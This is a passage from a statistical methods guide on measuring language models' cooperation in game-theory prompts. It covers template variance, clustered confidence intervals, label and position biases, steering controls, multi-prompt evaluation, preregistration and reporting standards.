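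Harmony also tests whether the model can use a payoff table. The 48 random games of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos included six in which both players have a dominant action and there is no dilemma. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-72B played the equilibrium in all six from the first round. In the 12 games whose only equilibrium requires randomizing between actions, no model came close to it. If a model fails even in Harmony, its result in the prisoner's dilemma is poor evidence about cooperation.

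For check 6, the researcher samples complete answers at temperature 1 from the same prompts, with the same chat template, if any. Suppose the two-token probability is 0.60 and the answer mass is 0.95. If the model keeps to any action it names, its cooperation rate must be between 57% and 62%. With 100 samples, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so an observed rate of 50% would be consistent with the readout, but 30% would not. If the readout and the sampled answers conflict, the sampled answers are the better guide to behaviour.

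### What 960 readings can support

Suppose a study uses 12 templates, four label-position cells and 20 payoff matrices, which makes 960 readings. The researcher first averages the 80 readings within each template. If the 12 template means average +0.4 and have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.8 / √12, or 0.23. For 12 values, the 95% interval extends 2.20 standard errors in each direction:

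0.4 ± 2.20 × 0.23 = −0.11 to +0.91

The interval includes zero, so the study has not established which way the model leans.

Treating the readings as independent would make the interval too narrow, because the 80 readings from one template share that template's effect. If the individual readings have a standard deviation of 1.67, the standard error would be 1.67 / √960, or 0.054, and the interval would run from +0.29 to +0.51. An interval this narrow would contain the average over all such templates only about 35% of the time.

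A variance-components analysis estimates how much of the variation comes from each part of the design. These invented variances are consistent with the example:

| Source | Variance | Averaged over | Contribution to the variance of the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and positions | 1.30 | All four cells | 0 |
| Templates | 0.62 | 12 | 0.052 |
| Payoff matrices | 0.24 | 20 | 0.012 |
| Templates × payoffs | 0.32 | 240 | 0.001 |
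| Other interactions | 0.32 | 960 | 0.0003 |

Labels and positions cause the most variation between readings, but they add nothing to the uncertainty in the mean because the design includes every combination of them. Templates cause less than half as much variance but most of the uncertainty in the mean.

The interval from −0.11 to +0.91 applies to these 20 payoff matrices. A claim about similar payoffs in general must also account for the variance between matrices, which widens the interval to about −0.14 to +0.94. *New Report*, released in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

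A researcher can also use these variances to work out where more readings would help. For the general claim, doubling the number of payoff matrices would lower the standard error from 0.26 to 0.24. Doubling the number of templates instead would require the same number of readings and lower it to 0.20.

Repeating the same prompt helps least. In Kishore's simulated ratings, five runs of one prompt on one model typically had an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when differences between prompts and models counted as error. Averaging five runs of the same prompt raised it to 0.78, while averaging four ratings from two prompts on two models raised it to 0.88. Repetition is even less useful for a logit readout, because a second forward pass gives the same logits apart from small rounding differences.

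More data from a single set-up can make an interval less trustworthy, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies. He replaced the voters with one judge model and one prompt, and compared the results with an average over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, the nominal 95% intervals contained that average only 78% of the time.

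A clustered bootstrap is an alternative when some templates have more readings than others. The software draws 12 templates at random with replacement, keeps all the readings from each, calculates the mean, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the means form the interval. Huang resampled moral dilemmas this way, so the effective sample size was at most 18 dilemmas, not 1.35 million answers. With only 12 templates, this simple bootstrap gives an interval that is too narrow (about −0.03 to +0.83 in the example), so the formula above is safer.

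The share of templates that agree in sign measures how consistent the result is across templates, which the mean does not. If the template means in the example follow a normal distribution, about 69% of templates favour cooperation, or roughly 8 out of 12. If each template were equally likely to favour either action, a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time, and a split of 10 to 2 or more would occur only 4% of the time. With 100 templates, the interval for the mean would shrink to between +0.24 and +0.56, which is clearly positive, but about 31 of the templates would still favour defection.

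None of these intervals reflects uncertainty about the effect of a feature that stayed the same in every prompt, such as the word "Cooperate" for the cooperative action. When Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated ratings, the combined ratings still met the usual standards for agreement with human raters.

### Sensitivity as a single number

Several indices summarise how much a model's answers depend on the prompt. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, take N prompts with the same intent. If y_j is the model's answer to prompt x_j and L_j is its length in tokens, their index is

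ψ = [1 / (N(N − 1))] Σ_i Σ_j (1 / L_j) × |log P(y_j | x_i) − log P(y_j | x_j)|

Each term in the index measures how much an answer's log-probability changes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it. The index can therefore be high even if the model always gives the same answer. It can be computed without a correct answer, so it suits games.

On MMLU, the base version of Llama 3 8B had an index of 1.11 for template changes, 0.11 for paraphrases and 0.09 for spelling errors. On open-ended instructions, paraphrases mattered more than templates (0.25 against 0.15). A cooperation readout resembles a multiple-choice question, so testing only paraphrases within one template could miss most of the variation.

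The closest equivalent for a cooperation readout is the average absolute gap between the logit differences of two templates, which is about 0.9 in the example. Like any index of this kind, it does not measure which way the model leans. Templates with logit differences from +3 to +5 can have the same index as templates with logit differences from −1 to +1, although only the second range leaves the direction in doubt.

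*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) keeps more of this information by reporting several accuracies, including an average over paraphrases and a strict accuracy that requires consistency across them. A study of cooperation could similarly report the share of payoff matrices in which the model favours cooperating in every template, alongside the average share across templates.

### Levels and changes

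Studies of training or steering measure how far an intervention moves the logit difference. This change is often easier to measure than the level itself. Suppose the mean over the same 12 templates rises from +0.4 to +0.9, the standard deviation is 0.8 both times, and the two sets of template means have a correlation of 0.9. The 12 changes then have a standard deviation of 0.36, and the interval for the mean change is +0.27 to +0.73. The increase is clear even though the starting level could have been zero. Treating the two sets as unrelated samples would give a much wider interval, from −0.18 to +1.18.

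Comparing readings before and after an intervention cancels out a model's label preference only if the intervention doesn't change that preference. Suppose a study always labels cooperation A, and the reading rises from +1.5 to +2.3 after training. The table shows two possible causes of the rise and how each would affect the reading if cooperation were labeled B.

| | Stance | Pull to A | Reading when cooperation is A | Reading when cooperation is B |
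|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +0.4 | +1.1 | +1.5 | −0.7 |
| After, if the stance changed | +1.2 | +1.1 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| After, if the pull changed | +0.4 | +1.9 | +2.3 | −1.5 |

When cooperation is labeled B, the reading rises by 0.8 if training changed the stance and falls by 0.8 if it changed the pull. The average change over both label assignments is +0.8 in the first case and zero in the second. Studies that measure changes therefore need crossed labels as much as studies that measure levels.

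Huang found that maximum reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for the answer printed last from −0.13 to −0.02, on a scale from −1 to +1, while its preference for one answer word persisted. Comparing the model with and without reasoning, with the answers printed in only one order, would mix the effect of the weaker position preference with any change in stance.

An intervention can also multiply every logit by the same factor. A factor of 1.5 turns a reading of +0.4 into +0.6, which looks like more cooperation. Games with negative readings help to distinguish this scaling from a general shift towards cooperation, because the same factor makes those readings more negative, whereas a shift makes them less negative.

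A control intervention can reveal such side effects. For training, the control can be a second copy of the model, trained for equally long on the same prompts but with the target answers shuffled. This copy becomes familiar with the format without learning to cooperate. For steering, the control can be a random vector of the same length. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tried three random vectors, which moved the readout erratically and sometimes in opposite directions. Their own vector gave more orderly results, so it did more than disturb the model.

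They also added the vector in the Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best if both choose Stag, but Hare is the safer choice. A stronger vector made Stag less likely (a correlation of −0.82), although it had made "Cooperate" more likely in the prisoner's dilemma (+0.93). The researchers argue that the vector doesn't merely encode the word "Defect", because it has an effect in a game with other action names. But a vector for cooperation in general should have made Stag more likely, so this result is evidence against interpreting the vector as one.

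### One standard format or many

Some researchers want everyone to use one good format, and others want results reported across many formats. The main argument for a standard is that unreported differences in format make published results impossible to compare. Gu and colleagues collected earlier scores on the science quiz ARC-Challenge. On a public leaderboard, Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 13B by 0.8 points (60.2% to 59.4%). In the documentation that came with Llama 3, it won by 11 points (78.6% to 67.6%).

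OLMES specifies the wording, spacing, worked examples and scoring method, and gives the reasons for each choice. It spreads the correct answers in its examples across the answer letters so that the model does not learn from them to favour A. A shared standard also prevents researchers from choosing a format because it gives a convenient result.

It is hard to find one format that is good for every model. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-scoring prompt often changed with the evaluation conditions, especially when the budget was small. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, ran 15 models on MMLU in 100 templates and found little consistency across models in which templates worked best. In an example from Hua and colleagues, replacing lettered options with numbered ones completely reversed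 the ranking of four models. If all studies standardized on one of these formats, they would all repeat the same error.

The effect of format depends partly on how many different questions the result covers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first on the whole of MMLU with every template that Polo and colleagues tried, but within a single subject, most models' accuracy varied by around 10 points between their best and worst templates. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes in wording affected models of different sizes, with and without reasoning, and could change their ranking. A set of prisoner's dilemma prompts is more like a single MMLU subject than the whole benchmark, because the questions are so similar that a template may shift all the answers in the same direction.

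In a game, checking answer mass (the total probability the model gives to the answer tokens) and sensitivity to payoffs can rule out bad formats, but several formats that pass may still give opposite results about whether the model leans toward cooperating or defecting.

A single prompt format is enough for tracking one model through training or comparing results between laboratories, as long as the conclusion is limited to that format. A general claim that a model leans towards cooperation also covers untested prompts, so it needs evidence from a range of formats. Researchers can do both by choosing a standard format in advance and reporting its result alongside the mean and range over the others.

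### The cost of many prompts

Reading the logits for 960 short prompts takes little computing. The cost rises when a model has to reason first, since a hundred sampled answers to each prompt would make 96,000 replies. Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval to reduce such costs by testing each template on only some of the questions:

1. Choose pairs of templates and questions so that every template, and every question, appears about equally often.
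2. Fit the model P(right answer) = σ(θ_i − β_j), where θ_i measures how well template i works, β_j is the difficulty of question j, and σ turns log-odds into a probability.
3. Use the fitted values for the untested pairs, and calculate the distribution of accuracy over all the templates.

PromptEval estimated the distribution of MMLU scores across 100 templates with about twice as many evaluations as it takes to test one. It estimated the median well but needed more data for the best and worst templates. This is a weakness when checking whether any reasonable template reverses the sign of the logit difference.

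The same idea works for logit differences, where θ_i − β_j predicts the reading directly. In the example, the researcher could give each template 5 of the 20 payoff matrices, so that every matrix appears in three templates. This takes 240 readings instead of 960 and raises the standard error only from 0.23 to 0.24. The design should keep all four label-position cells.

When a prompt has too many features to test every combination of settings, a researcher can draw the settings at random, as *SEAM* (2024) does. A pilot study can show which features need the most readings. On a safety test, Messing estimated that using three prompts and three judge models would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the usual design. Using five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the usual cost.

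*SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends sampling until the estimate is precise enough or the money runs out. In the example, narrowing the interval to ±0.3 would take about 30 templates. The researcher should set a target width for the interval and ignore the estimate's sign when deciding whether to stop, because adding templates until the interval excludes zero raises the chance of finding a leaning that does not exist.

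### Choices made after seeing the results

A researcher who tests many templates could report only the most striking result. If a model's logit difference averages zero across templates and the template means have a standard deviation of 0.8, the highest of 12 means will average about +1.3, or odds of nearly 4 to 1 for cooperation. Combining the 12 templates with two spellings, three label sets and two ways of averaging would give 144 possible results.

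This can also happen without intent to mislead. In a 2025 study cited by Messing, Baumann and colleagues used language models to label texts in 37 tasks and then tested hypotheses on the labels. With the best models, about 31% of the hypotheses led to wrong conclusions, depending on the model and prompt. Someone who chose these settings to deceive could have reversed the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

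Preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data, limits this freedom. For a cooperation study, the plan should name the answer tokens, templates, label sets, exclusion rules and main statistic, and state what result would count as a leaning. But a logit readout takes seconds, so a researcher can try it before writing the plan. A better safeguard is to develop the measure on one set of templates and then run it once on a second set, preferably written by someone else. Unplanned analyses are still useful if the paper labels them as unplanned and publishes the results for every template.

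### Reporting checklist

- The model's version, access date and number format. Huang documents changes in behaviour under an unchanged model name.
- The number of reasoning tokens the model actually used. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used none in 96.5% of Huang's calls.
- The full text and exact ending of every template, and whether the researcher applied the chat template.
- The answer tokens with their IDs, and the method of combining spellings.
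- The mean and lowest answer mass for each template.
- The stance, label pull, position pull and interaction for each set of labels.
- The number of templates, the mean and standard deviation of their results, the clustered interval and the share that agree in sign.
- The results for each game, including Harmony.
- The cooperation rate in sampled answers, with the temperature and number of samples.
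- For an intervention, the change under each labelling and the result of the control.
- The preregistered plan, all exclusions, the code and the individual readings.
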